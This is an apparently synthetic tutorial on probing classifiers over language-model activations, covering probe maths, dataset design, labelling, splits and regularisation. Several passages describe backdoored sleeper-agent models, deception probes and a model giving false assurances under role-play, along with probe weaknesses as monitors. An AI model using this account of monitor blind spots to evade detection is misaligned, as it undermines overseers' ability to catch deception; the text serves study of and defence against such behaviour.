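# Probing classifiers on neural network activations: design, accuracy and spurious correlations

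## What a probing classifier is and what it is used for

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to predict some property. The property can be grammatical, such as a word's part of speech, or relevant to safety, such as whether a request is harmful or a statement is false. Training the probe does not change the network. Researchers have used probes since the mid-2010s to study what neural networks represent, and more recently to monitor large language models.

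### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a series of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per token and computes a new vector of the same length for each. An activation is the vector computed at one layer for one token. A model with 30 layers therefore produces 600 activations for a text of 20 tokens, and in a large model each activation contains thousands of numbers.

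Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds its output to a running vector for each token, which researchers call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, describe the update at layer l in two steps, which come to this once one leaves out a rescaling operation:

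```
m_l = h_(l-1) + Attention_l(h_(l-1))
h_l = m_l + MLP_l(m_l)
```

Here h_l is the residual stream after layer l. The attention step brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step transforms each token's vector separately. Each layer adds to the stream, so a probe on h_l reads the sum of the initial token vector and everything the layers up to l have added. Because of the attention steps, the activation for the last token of a prompt can carry information about the whole prompt.

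The researcher runs labelled texts through a frozen model, one whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) are kept fixed, then saves the activations from a chosen layer and trains the probe on them. Only the probe's parameters change. If training also changed the model's weights, the model would adapt to the probe, and the results would no longer describe the original network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once.

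### The formal framework

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives a formal description with these parts:

- f is the original model. It maps an input x to an output ŷ, and its developers trained it on an original dataset, D_O.
- f_l(x) is the representation of x at layer l of f.
- g is the probe. It maps f_l(x) to a predicted property ẑ.
- D_P is the probing dataset, a set of inputs x with their correct labels z for the property.
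- PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P) is the performance that the researcher reports, for example accuracy.

In Belinkov's example, f is a model that labels the sentiment of a text, and the probe g predicts parts of speech from the activations of f. Since f was not trained to output parts of speech, the probe tests for something f may have learned while being trained to label sentiment.

The notation also shows that a probe's accuracy depends on the probe, the model, the model's training data and the probing dataset. Two groups can report different accuracies for the same property in the same model because they used different examples. Belinkov remarked in 2021 that few studies had looked at how the size and composition of the probing dataset affect the result.

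In information theory, training g can also be described as estimating the mutual information between the activation and the property, which is how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the property. Alain and Bengio built their paper around a complication with this view. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, processing can lose information about the input but can never add any, so a late layer cannot contain more information about what an image shows than an early layer does. If probe accuracy depended only on the amount of information, it could only stay level or fall with depth.

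They trained linear probes to predict the class of an image from successive points in ResNet-50, an image classifier. The probes' error on validation images fell at almost every step, from 99% at the raw input to 94% after the first block and 31% after the last. The later layers held no more information about the class, but they held it in a form that a linear classifier could use. Probe accuracy thus measures how accessible a property is to a given kind of classifier. Researchers disagree about how powerful that classifier should be.

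### The logistic-regression probe

A standard probe for a yes-or-no property is logistic regression:

```
p = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(-s))
```

In this formula, x is the activation itself, which Belinkov writes as f_l(x). The vector w holds one weight for each number in the activation, w·x is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability that the property is present.

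Suppose a probe for harmful requests has the weights w = (0.8, −0.4, 1.2) and the constant b = −1.6, and a request produces the activation x = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5). Multiplying each weight by the matching activation value gives 1.6, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 2.6. Adding b gives a raw score of 1.0, and the sigmoid function converts this to a probability of about 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the request. Another request with the activation (0.5, 1.0, −0.5) gets a raw score of −2.2 and a probability of about 0.10, so the probe does not flag it.

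Training finds the w and b that minimise the average cross-entropy loss on the labelled examples. The loss is −ln(p) for a positive example and −ln(1 − p) for a negative one. If both requests above were harmful, the first would contribute a loss of about 0.3 and the second about 2.3, so training would adjust the weights mainly to reduce the second loss. The problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio note, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

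The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the threshold defines a flat surface perpendicular to w. The probe works well if most positives lie on one side of this surface and most negatives on the other. The property is then linearly separable, or nearly so. For a property with several values, Alain and Bengio used softmax(Wh + b), where h is the activation and W has one row of weights per class. With two classes, only the difference between the rows matters, and the formula reduces to the sigmoid above.

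### Basic measures

Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly. A few other terms come up in almost every evaluation of a probe:

- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is a perfect ranking in reverse.
- The false positive rate is the share of negatives that the probe flags at a given threshold.
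- The false negative rate is the share of positives that the probe misses at a given threshold.
- Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the training examples and those that the probe later meets.

Moving the threshold changes the two error rates but not AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. With a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the probe in the example would have let both requests through.

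### History

Belinkov traces the method to two 2015 papers on word embeddings, which are fixed vectors that each represent a single word. In *What's in an Embedding?*, Köhn trained linear classifiers on the embeddings of words in seven languages to predict features such as part of speech, case and tense. Köhn compared each accuracy with a lower bound, from always guessing the most common class, and an approximate upper bound. The upper bound is below 100% because a word like "put" has one vector but can be past or present, so no classifier that uses only the vector can always be right. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues used logistic regression to predict facts about countries and cities from the vectors of their names. On yes-or-no facts about countries outside the training data, the accuracy was 0.90, compared with 0.86 for always giving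 the more common answer and 0.96 for a model that had the facts themselves as input. In 2016, Alain and Bengio applied the same idea to the inside of vision networks, with a separate probe at each layer.

Other groups turned to sentence embeddings, single vectors that represent whole sentences. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tested whether a classifier could recover a sentence's length, its words and their order. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, extended the approach to ten tasks, from sentence length to the tense of the main verb, with 100,000 training sentences per task and equal numbers in every class. By 2024 researchers were also trying probes as monitors of large language models. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid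 and colleagues from that year on a "sleeper agent", a model with a planted backdoor. The model behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and followed a hidden harmful policy when the year was 2024. The experimenters took question-and-answer pairs such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer yes or no, and computed the difference between the average activations for the two answers. Scoring prompts along this direction separated those with the trigger from those without it at an AUROC above 99%, although the pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed this to the two groups of activations lying so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The result is therefore weak evidence about misbehaviour that nobody planted, which might change the activations less.

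### Two uses of a probe

The linguistic studies use probes to test whether a model encodes a property. An operator, who runs a model for users, can use a probe as a detector, like the sleeper-agent one, that needs little extra compute. The model already computes its activations for every request, so a logistic-regression probe adds only a short sum per activation, while having a second language model read every request adds a full run of that model.

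A scientist needs to know that a property is recoverable because of something the model learned, and high accuracy alone cannot show this. Alain and Bengio probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits before it had any training, and the test error still dropped from 8% to 2% across its layers of random weights. An accuracy of 98% on that task would therefore not be evidence that the network had learned anything. It is also useful to compare a probe's accuracy with what simpler representations achieve. Conneau and colleagues found that the average of a sentence's word vectors predicts the tense of the main verb well, even though averaging discards word order and with it most of the evidence for which verb is the main one. In 95.2% of their test sentences, the tense of the main verb was also the most common tense in the sentence, so a classifier could do well by picking the most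 common tense.

A probe can correctly read a property from activations that do not "encode" it in the usual sense. Adi and colleagues found that a probe could predict sentence length from averaged word vectors with 45% to 65% accuracy, against about 20% for always guessing the most common length class. When they replaced every word with a random one, accuracy dropped only slightly. They believe the length information comes mainly from the averaging itself, because the average of many roughly zero-centred vectors tends to be smaller in magnitude than the average of a few. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, uses "representation" only for internal states that stand for something in the world, not for every pattern of activity. By that definition, the magnitude of an average is unlikely to count as a representation of sentence length, however accurately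 a probe can read it. Probe accuracy also does not show whether the model uses the information.

Belinkov observes that researchers have taken good probing results as signs of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining these words. Relative claims are safer, such as the claim that a property is easier to extract from one representation than from another. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because the information may be missing or the probe may be too weak to extract it.

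An operator needs a probe that catches enough of the right cases in live traffic, at a threshold that produces a tolerable number of false alarms. Suppose a probe reaches 95% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, with both error rates at 5%. For a scientist, this is a strong result compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But if only one live request in a thousand is harmful, then among 100,000 requests the probe catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about 98% of its alarms are false. That can be acceptable if a flag only sends the request to a more careful check, but not if it blocks the user. Barez and colleagues count early triage among the appropriate uses of probes.

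When a property is rare, a classifier can also reach high accuracy without ever detecting it. Gupta and colleagues report that on yes-or-no facts about cities, always giving the more common answer was right 97% of the time, because most of the facts hold for very few cities. The logistic regression reached 99%, only two points higher, even though the baseline never identifies a city with a rare attribute.

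The mismatch can also help the operator. Gupta and colleagues predicted countries' telephone calling codes from word vectors trained on news text. The typical error in a country's rank was 12% of the length of the list, against 27% for guessing the average. Calling codes follow geography, with those beginning with 3 in southern and eastern Europe and those beginning with 4 in the west and north, and word vectors carry a good deal of information about location. Predictions of numeric ISO country codes, which run roughly in alphabetical order, were slightly worse than the baseline. The probe is good enough for someone who only wants a rough guess at a calling code, but a scientist who concluded that the vectors encode calling codes as such would have mistaken a confounder, a property that goes together with the target in the data, for the target. Its guesses are reliable only while location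 and calling code go together. If a country in western Europe received a code from the African range, the probe would probably still predict a European one.

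## Writing and labelling the examples

A probe learns whatever best separates its positive examples from its negative ones, so the choice of examples largely determines what it detects. Writing and labelling them starts with defining the target property.

### Defining the target property

A definition is usable when two people who apply it separately give most texts the same label. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built probes for four concepts (ambition, investigation, democracy and envy). They drafted a definition of each concept and had a language model that had not seen the draft generate examples. Each researcher then relabelled the examples independently. They added features they had relied on but left out of the draft, and dropped those that turned out not to matter. After two or three rounds, they defined ambition as a character's wish to reach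 a goal, a result or a higher status through effort, skill or courage.

Four annotators then labelled 397 examples for ambition and 500 for envy. The researchers measured the agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

```
kappa = (P_o - P_e) / (1 - P_e)
```

P_o is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of annotators, and P_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa was 0.75 for both concepts. If chance agreement is 50%, two annotators agreed on about 88% of the examples and disagreed on roughly one in eight, even though the definitions had been carefully refined.

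Agreement between people is not enough when the property belongs to the model and not to the text. A reader can see ambition in a sentence, but cannot see whether a model means to deceive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they would need to test a detector of strategic deception, by which they mean systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They give three reasons:

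- Some deceptive behaviour is only a trained reflex. A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything.
- The model may be playing a role. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who has a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false assurance, but wrapped it in descriptions of its own posture and gaze, as in a short story.
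- A prompt can change what the model believes. When the system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept to this under ordinary questioning. Smith and colleagues think its beliefs about its identity had really changed, in which case it was not lying.

Under MASK's rule, the agent's answer is dishonest because it contradicts a fact given in the prompt. Two people applying that rule would give the answer the same label, but both could be wrong about whether the model was deceiving anyone. Examples are easier to collect for a simpler target, such as statements the model believes to be false, but Smith and colleagues find that versions of all three problems remain.

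### Sources of texts

Texts written by people, such as emails or real user requests, have the variety of the inputs a deployed probe will receive. But the researcher cannot control which other features correlate with the target property, and positive examples may be rare. A language model can generate thousands of examples to specification, but they tend to share the model's own patterns of wording and content.

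McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. When they asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied too much on particular words to mark the difference. They then had it write a varied set of situations first, then messages for each situation in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. They also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses which words occur but not their order, and removed examples in which words like "minor" or "trivial" revealed the label.

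A probe trained only on these generated texts reached a mean AUROC above 0.95 on development samples from outside datasets, which included medical records and chatbot conversations. Adding just 32 examples from the datasets used for testing, half of them high-stakes, improved the probes considerably. The generated texts remained useful even with 256 such examples. It is therefore reasonable for someone with little real data to start with many generated texts and a few dozen real examples.

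### On-policy and off-policy text

A probe for the model's own behaviour, such as lying, needs example answers. These are on-policy if the probed model generated them and off-policy if they come from somewhere else. The researcher places off-policy answers in the model's turn of the conversation, which is called prefilling.

Prefilling lets the researcher put the same answer under two different instructions and include behaviour that the model almost never produces. On-policy answers match what the probe will be used on, but the researcher has to wait for the behaviour or provoke it, and then work out which answers show it. Provoking it introduces confounders, as the role-playing agent illustrates.

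Models process their own text differently from text written by other models. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct its own answers to 20 prompts and four other models' answers to the same prompts. They measured the entropy of its predictions, which is low when the model is confident about the next token. Entropy was lowest on Llama's own answers, and each of the other four models also had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

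On-policy and prefilled answers also differ in the activations they produce. Asvin G. and Lindsey grouped activations by how surprising the latest token was and by how uncertain the model was about the next one, then averaged each group. They did this separately for conversations containing the model's own answers and for conversations containing a small Qwen model's answers in the same chat format. The averages varied along nearly perpendicular directions in the two cases. This result concerns the model's representation of its own uncertainty, and a property such as harmful intent might still have the same direction in both kinds of text. But if all honest answers in a dataset are on-policy and all dishonest ones are prefilled, a probe can separate them by origin instead of honesty.

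A small experiment on LessWrong, *testing few shot coup probes*, found that adding training examples, half of them off-policy, can make a probe worse. It used models with planted backdoors and probes that averaged activations over part or all of the response. In one test, which averaged over only the first five response tokens, a probe trained on five benign and five malicious on-policy answers did better than one trained on 313 benign on-policy, five malicious on-policy and 308 malicious off-policy answers. When the probes averaged over the whole response, however, those for one of the backdoors were perfect even when trained without any malicious on-policy answers. The backdoors were artificial and the result changed with the choice of tokens, so the experiment does not show in general how many off-policy examples are worth one on-policy example. It does support collecting at least a few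 on-policy positives, even if they are used only for testing.

### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair consists of two examples that differ in the target property and in as little else as possible. In practice, the differences between the two examples define what the probe detects. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies and deception, focusing mainly on their training data. Some of these probes learned from true and false statements, and others from a model instructed to be honest or deceptive.

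Abdelwahab and colleagues took passages of one to three sentences from books on Project Gutenberg and kept 30,000 that were coherent and about people, to use as templates for their pairs. For each template it received, GPT-4o wrote one text with the concept and one without, both imitating the template's sentence structure. For ambition, one pair was "I aim to reach a million followers this year," announced Jake confidently, and "I need the followers to see this," posted Sarah with certainty. The setting changed every five examples, from sport to politics to science.

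They then relabelled every text and kept only the pairs whose two halves received opposite labels. This made the classes equal in size and put each template in each class once, so sentence structure alone could not predict the label. They also removed pairs that named the concept, such as any with a word beginning with "ambit" or "aspir". The final datasets had between 8,296 and 15,350 examples per concept.

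Even after the matching, the vocabulary of the texts still helped to identify ambition. A probe on the average of each text's initial token vectors, before any layer of Llama-3-8B had processed them, reached 87% accuracy, compared with 92% for a probe on the last token's activation after the final layer. Some difference in vocabulary is unavoidable, since people express ambition in words like "aim" and "reach", but it means that most of the probe's accuracy on these short texts does not require a language model that understands them. The prompt for the negative examples also ruled out texts about the opposite of the concept, so the accuracy is little evidence of how the probe would treat a character who has given up on a goal.

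Deception researchers often use instruction pairs, in which two examples have different instructions but the same answer. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common version. One system prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers prefill the same statement after both prompts and train the probe on all but its last five tokens. For one statement, the training data therefore include "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false. The label records only which instruction the model received.

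They trained 2,000 such probes, varying four things: the instruction pair, the set of facts, the choice of tokens and the layer. An analysis of variance, which divides the variation in the probes' scores among its possible causes, gave these shares:

| Factor | Share of the variance in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% |
| Layer | 2.7% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% |
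| Unexplained | 23.6% |

The table shows that rewording the instructions can change a deception probe far more than swapping one list of facts for another. It does not show that training texts matter little in general, because a factor's share depends on how widely the experimenters vary it. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 new instruction pairs but tried only three layers and twelve sets of simple facts.

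The effect varied widely across the ten test datasets. On the MASK questions about known facts, the common pair produced an AUROC of 0.374, so it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. A pair about lying under pressure raised this to 0.697. On a dataset in which the model had to convince someone of a falsehood, the common pair scored 0.984 and the best alternative scored 0.985. The average gain was 0.108, but this figure is inflated because the researchers chose the best of 16 pairs separately for each dataset after seeing the scores. When they chose the pair on one half of a dataset and tested it on the other, it was again the best of the 16 in 45% of cases, compared with 6% expected by chance.

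Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intent to deceive, because the instruction matters far more than the facts. Their data also fit the possibility that the probe learned only to recognise which kind of instruction the model was given, since the researchers supplied every answer during training and the model never chose to say anything false. Both instructions begin with "Pretend", so the earlier doubt about role-play applies here too.

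### Labelling

Few projects can label thousands of examples by hand, so most use a language model and check a sample. Abdelwahab and colleagues revised the prompt for their labelling model until the model agreed with at least 90% of several hundred human labels. The model reached 98% agreement for ambition and 93% for envy. They had first removed the examples on which the annotators were divided or unsure, so these figures hold only for clear cases. For the other two concepts, a single annotator labelled the examples, and the model matched 92% of those labels. If 8% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect probe would appear to be only 92% accurate.

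McKenzie and colleagues removed unclear cases from their data too. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each text and its confidence in that rating, both from 1 to 10, and they discarded texts with stakes from 4 to 7 or confidence below 8. They filtered the outside test datasets in the same way. This made the labels cleaner, and they agreed well with a sample labelled by hand, but the test leaves out the borderline conversations that an operator's probe would have to score. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and test data, so if it misjudged what counts as "high stakes", the same error could appear in both sets of labels without lowering the probe's score.

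Labels for dishonesty need a further check, because a model may give a wrong answer only because it can't produce the right one. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, used only MASK questions that the model had answered correctly under neutral prompts. Another approach is to read the model's written reasoning and label an answer deceptive if the reasoning includes a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept such a plan as fairly unambiguous evidence of deception in current models, but this method labels all unstated deception as honest, so a probe trained on these labels might detect only talk about deceiving.

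### Duplicates and splits

The researcher should remove duplicates before splitting the data, because a probe can classify a test text correctly by memorising it if the same text is in the training set. Removing exact copies is not enough with generated text. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam messages and automatically rejected every batch that contained a copy of an existing one. When they read the remaining messages, they found that some were still highly similar.

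After a random split into training and test sets, a probe can still score well by recognising topics instead of harm. Suppose a researcher collects 2,000 requests, 100 on each of 20 topics. Ten topics are harmful, such as explosives, poisons and card fraud, and ten are harmless, such as cooking, travel and tax returns. A random 80/20 split puts about 80 requests from each topic in the training set and about 20 in the test set. A probe that has learned to recognise the 20 topics, and nothing about harm, can then get almost every test request right.

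In a grouped split, all examples that share some feature, such as their topic, go to the same side. If the researcher keeps card fraud and tax returns entirely out of training, a probe trained on the other 18 topics can reliably score card fraud above tax returns only if it has learned something that card fraud shares with explosives and poisons.

A probe that performs well on held-out topics may still rely on an artefact. If most of the harmful requests begin "Give me step-by-step instructions for", the phrase will occur on both sides of a split by topic, and the researcher has to hold out whole templates to expose it. Holding out a source, such as one website or one generating model, tests for reliance on habits of style that run through all its topics and templates. The two halves of a contrast pair should also stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise the probe may be trained on a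 template with one label and tested on it with the opposite label, which can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the target.

Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on 80% of each of their ten deception datasets and tested them on the remaining 20%. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. On the same datasets, the probe trained on the common instruction pair scored between 0.374 and 0.984. Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap, because the instruction pair may also be a poor stand-in for some of these kinds of deception. But a probe's near-perfect score on held-out examples from its own dataset does not show that it detects deception elsewhere. Abdelwahab and colleagues give a similar warning about their own accuracies, because one model wrote all their training and test examples from the same prompts.

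### How many positive examples are needed

When a behaviour is rare, someone building a probe for it has thousands of negative examples and only a few positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether it is better to use all the negatives or only as many as there are positives. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9b to recognise spam in the Enron email collection, with up to 1,750 negatives, and probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to recognise dishonest answers in MASK, with up to 340. They also tested the spam probes on text messages. The table shows the average effect of using the extra negatives, for the five types of probe with the highest AUROC. Recall is the share of positives that a probe catches, measured here at a false positive rate of 1%.

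| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

With ten positives or fewer, the extra negatives clearly helped on the data the probe had trained on. This is probably because many directions in a space with thousands of dimensions can separate a handful of examples, and a large set of negatives rules out the directions along which ordinary text varies anyway. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave each positive more weight in the loss of their linear probes so that the negatives would not outweigh the few positives. The benefit of the extra negatives did not carry over reliably to text messages, where recall fell.

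They also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam in the style of the real examples to increase the number of positives. For the five best types of probe, doubling the positives this way worked best, raising AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Averaged over all 13 types, tripling worked best. Performance fell at ten or twenty times the original number, which they attribute to the probes learning GPT-4o-mini's style.

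The title overstates what these experiments can support. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and the researchers made the task easier still by testing only on emails that the model classified correctly when asked. They probed one layer per model and did not tune the probes on separate data, which is realistic when positive examples are scarce. They also drew the positive examples at random from a varied collection. Ten examples of misbehaviour from a single incident would share a topic, a setting and probably a style, so they would be much less useful for training a probe to detect the next incident.

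## Choosing the classifier and how much capacity it gets

A researcher can train many kinds of classifier on the same labelled activations. These classifiers differ mainly in capacity, the range of functions they can fit. A linear probe can only separate the classes with a flat surface, while a nonlinear probe can also use a curved or folded one. The probes described here take a single activation as input, so for a text with many tokens, the researcher must first pool the activations into one.

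### Linear probes

The simplest probe uses the difference between the class means:

```
w = μ₊ − μ₋
score = w·x
```

Here μ₊ is the average activation of the positive examples and μ₋ is the average activation of the negative ones. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) puts the threshold halfway between the scores of the two means. The method needs no optimisation and has no settings to tune.

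Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also takes into account how the activations vary within each class:

```
w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)
```

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting each activation's class mean. Its entries measure how strongly each pair of activation dimensions varies together. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label.

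Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression finds the same direction as LDA if the data are unlimited and both classes have the same covariance. A fourth option, the linear support vector machine, picks the surface that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

A small example shows how the directions can differ. Suppose an activation has two numbers. A true statement adds (1, 0) to it, and a false one adds (−1, 0). A second feature, unrelated to truth, adds either (2, 2) or (−2, −2). The activation is then (3, 2) or (−1, −2) for a true statement, and (1, 2) or (−3, −2) for a false one.

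The difference between the means is (2, 0), exactly the direction of truth. But a probe with these weights uses only the first number, and it misclassifies (−1, −2) and (1, 2), half of the cases. If we add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ to make it invertible, LDA gives a direction very close to (1, −1). Subtracting the second number from the first cancels the unrelated feature and classifies all four cases correctly.

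The direction that best classifies a property is therefore not always the direction along which the model represents it. Marks and Tegmark consider this a weakness of logistic regression when the goal is to find the model's own representation. They trained probes on statements about cities, then added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words to make the model call them true. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model became as confident in the false statements as it was in true ones, the mean-difference direction scored 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B and the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13, although the two probes had classified these statements about equally well. The difference nearly disappeared in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the scores were 0.58 and 0.55.

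Marks and Tegmark used the LDA correction only when the training and test examples came from the same dataset. Σ describes how unrelated features vary in that dataset, and these features may vary differently in other datasets.

### Standardising and regularising

To standardise activations, the researcher subtracts each dimension's training-set mean and divides by its training-set standard deviation. The researcher uses the same means and standard deviations to standardise the test activations, so that nothing about the test set leaks into training.

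Scale matters because some models have a few activations that are far larger than the rest. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found values of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, while those of Llama-3-8B stayed around 30 to 40. Values that large can dominate a difference of means even if they have little to do with the label. Standardising corrects only for the differences in scale, while LDA also corrects for correlations between activations.

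Regularising means adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. The two common penalties are:

```
L2: loss + λ(w₁² + w₂² + ... + w_d²)
L1: loss + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + ... + |w_d|)
```

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the researcher normally chooses it on validation data. Some penalty is almost always necessary because, with thousands of numbers per activation, a linear probe can usually separate a few hundred training examples perfectly. Once it does, doubling every weight reduces the loss further, so without a penalty the weights would grow without limit.

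The penalties also make scale matter for logistic regression. If one number varies between −100 and 100 and another between −1 and 1, a weight of 0.01 on the first has the same effect on the score as a weight of 1 on the second. The L2 penalty on the first weight is 10,000 times smaller, so the probe will favour the first number unless you standardise both.

The strength of the L2 penalty also affects the direction that logistic regression finds. With classes of equal size, a very strong penalty pushes the direction towards the difference between the class means. A weak penalty lets the direction tilt to cancel unrelated features, as in the example above. A strong penalty can therefore be useful when there are too few examples to estimate how those features vary.

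Li and Subramani fitted a ridge regression, which predicts labels coded as 0 or 1 and combines squared error with an L2 penalty. Its weights have an exact formula:

```
W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY
```

X holds one activation per row, Y holds the labels and I is the identity matrix. A single calculation replaces step-by-step training, which is convenient for a study with probes at every layer of 25 models.

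### Why sparse probes are unstable

L1 regularisation sets most weights to exactly zero because its pull on a weight stays constant until the weight reaches zero, whereas the pull of an L2 penalty weakens as the weight shrinks. Researchers use L1 probes to find a small set of neurons (individual numbers inside the model) that seem to encode a property.

The set of neurons L1 selects is unstable when neurons are correlated. Suppose two neurons always have the same value and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on them. The L1 penalty is 1 whether the weights are (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5). The L2 penalty is 1 for the first two and 0.5 for the third, so L2 divides the weight evenly. If the two neurons are almost identical, L1 tends to give all the weight to whichever does slightly better on the training examples, and changing a few of those examples can reverse the choice.

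Gao and colleagues used L1 probes to identify "H-Neurons", which were supposed to be linked to hallucination. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B, with 348,160 neurons as input. The probes kept between four and ten neurons and still detected wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.974 on biomedical questions, about 0.81 on trivia and 0.628 on open web questions.

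The choice of neurons was less reliable. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe left out. Cavus and colleagues also refitted each probe on five random resamples of its training data and compared the selections by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The average similarities were between 0.45 and 0.69. The average for trivia was 0.47, which for two sets of ten neurons would mean about six in common.

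They also ranked the neurons with an L2 probe. Of the k neurons that L1 selected, at most a quarter were among the L2 probe's top k. This low overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because L2 spreads weight across correlated neurons and can lower the rank of all of them. But together with the resampling, it shows that a sparse probe can detect hallucination well without identifying a unique set of hallucination neurons. A common remedy is the elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties so that correlated neurons tend to be selected or dropped together.

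### Multilayer perceptrons

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer computes:

```
p = softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁x))
```

W₁ turns the activation into a shorter list of hidden values, the ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, and W₂ combines the result into class scores. This description omits constants. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses a larger design that Azaria and Mitchell introduced to detect false statements. It has three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, this probe has about 1.09 million parameters, compared with 4,097 for logistic regression.

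An MLP can detect combinations that a linear probe cannot. Suppose one number in the activation, a, is 1 if a sentence's core claim is true and 0 if it is false, and another, n, is 1 if the sentence contains "not" and 0 otherwise. "Paris is not in Spain" has a = 0 and n = 1, and it is true. A sentence is true if exactly one of the two numbers is 1, so no linear probe on a and n can separate all true sentences from false ones. An MLP with two hidden units can separate them by computing ReLU(a − n) + ReLU(n − a), which is 1 for true sentences and 0 for false ones.

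It is debatable whether this MLP has found the truth of the sentence in the activation, because the model represented the claim and the negation but the probe combined them.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) were concerned that researchers would credit the model with a task that a strong probe could learn by itself. If an activation preserves everything about its input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough examples can learn any task from it. Hewitt and Liang therefore proposed measuring how well the same kind of probe learns a task that the model cannot have learned.

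The main example in "Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" is part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, using activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, and about 40,000 training sentences. The control task gives every distinct word a random tag, drawn according to how common the tags are in the real data, and the word keeps that tag wherever it occurs. If "run" is assigned the preposition tag, every "run" in the training and test sets is labelled a preposition, whatever the sentence. A probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag, which works on the test set because most test words also occur in training.

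Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang reported these percentages for the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
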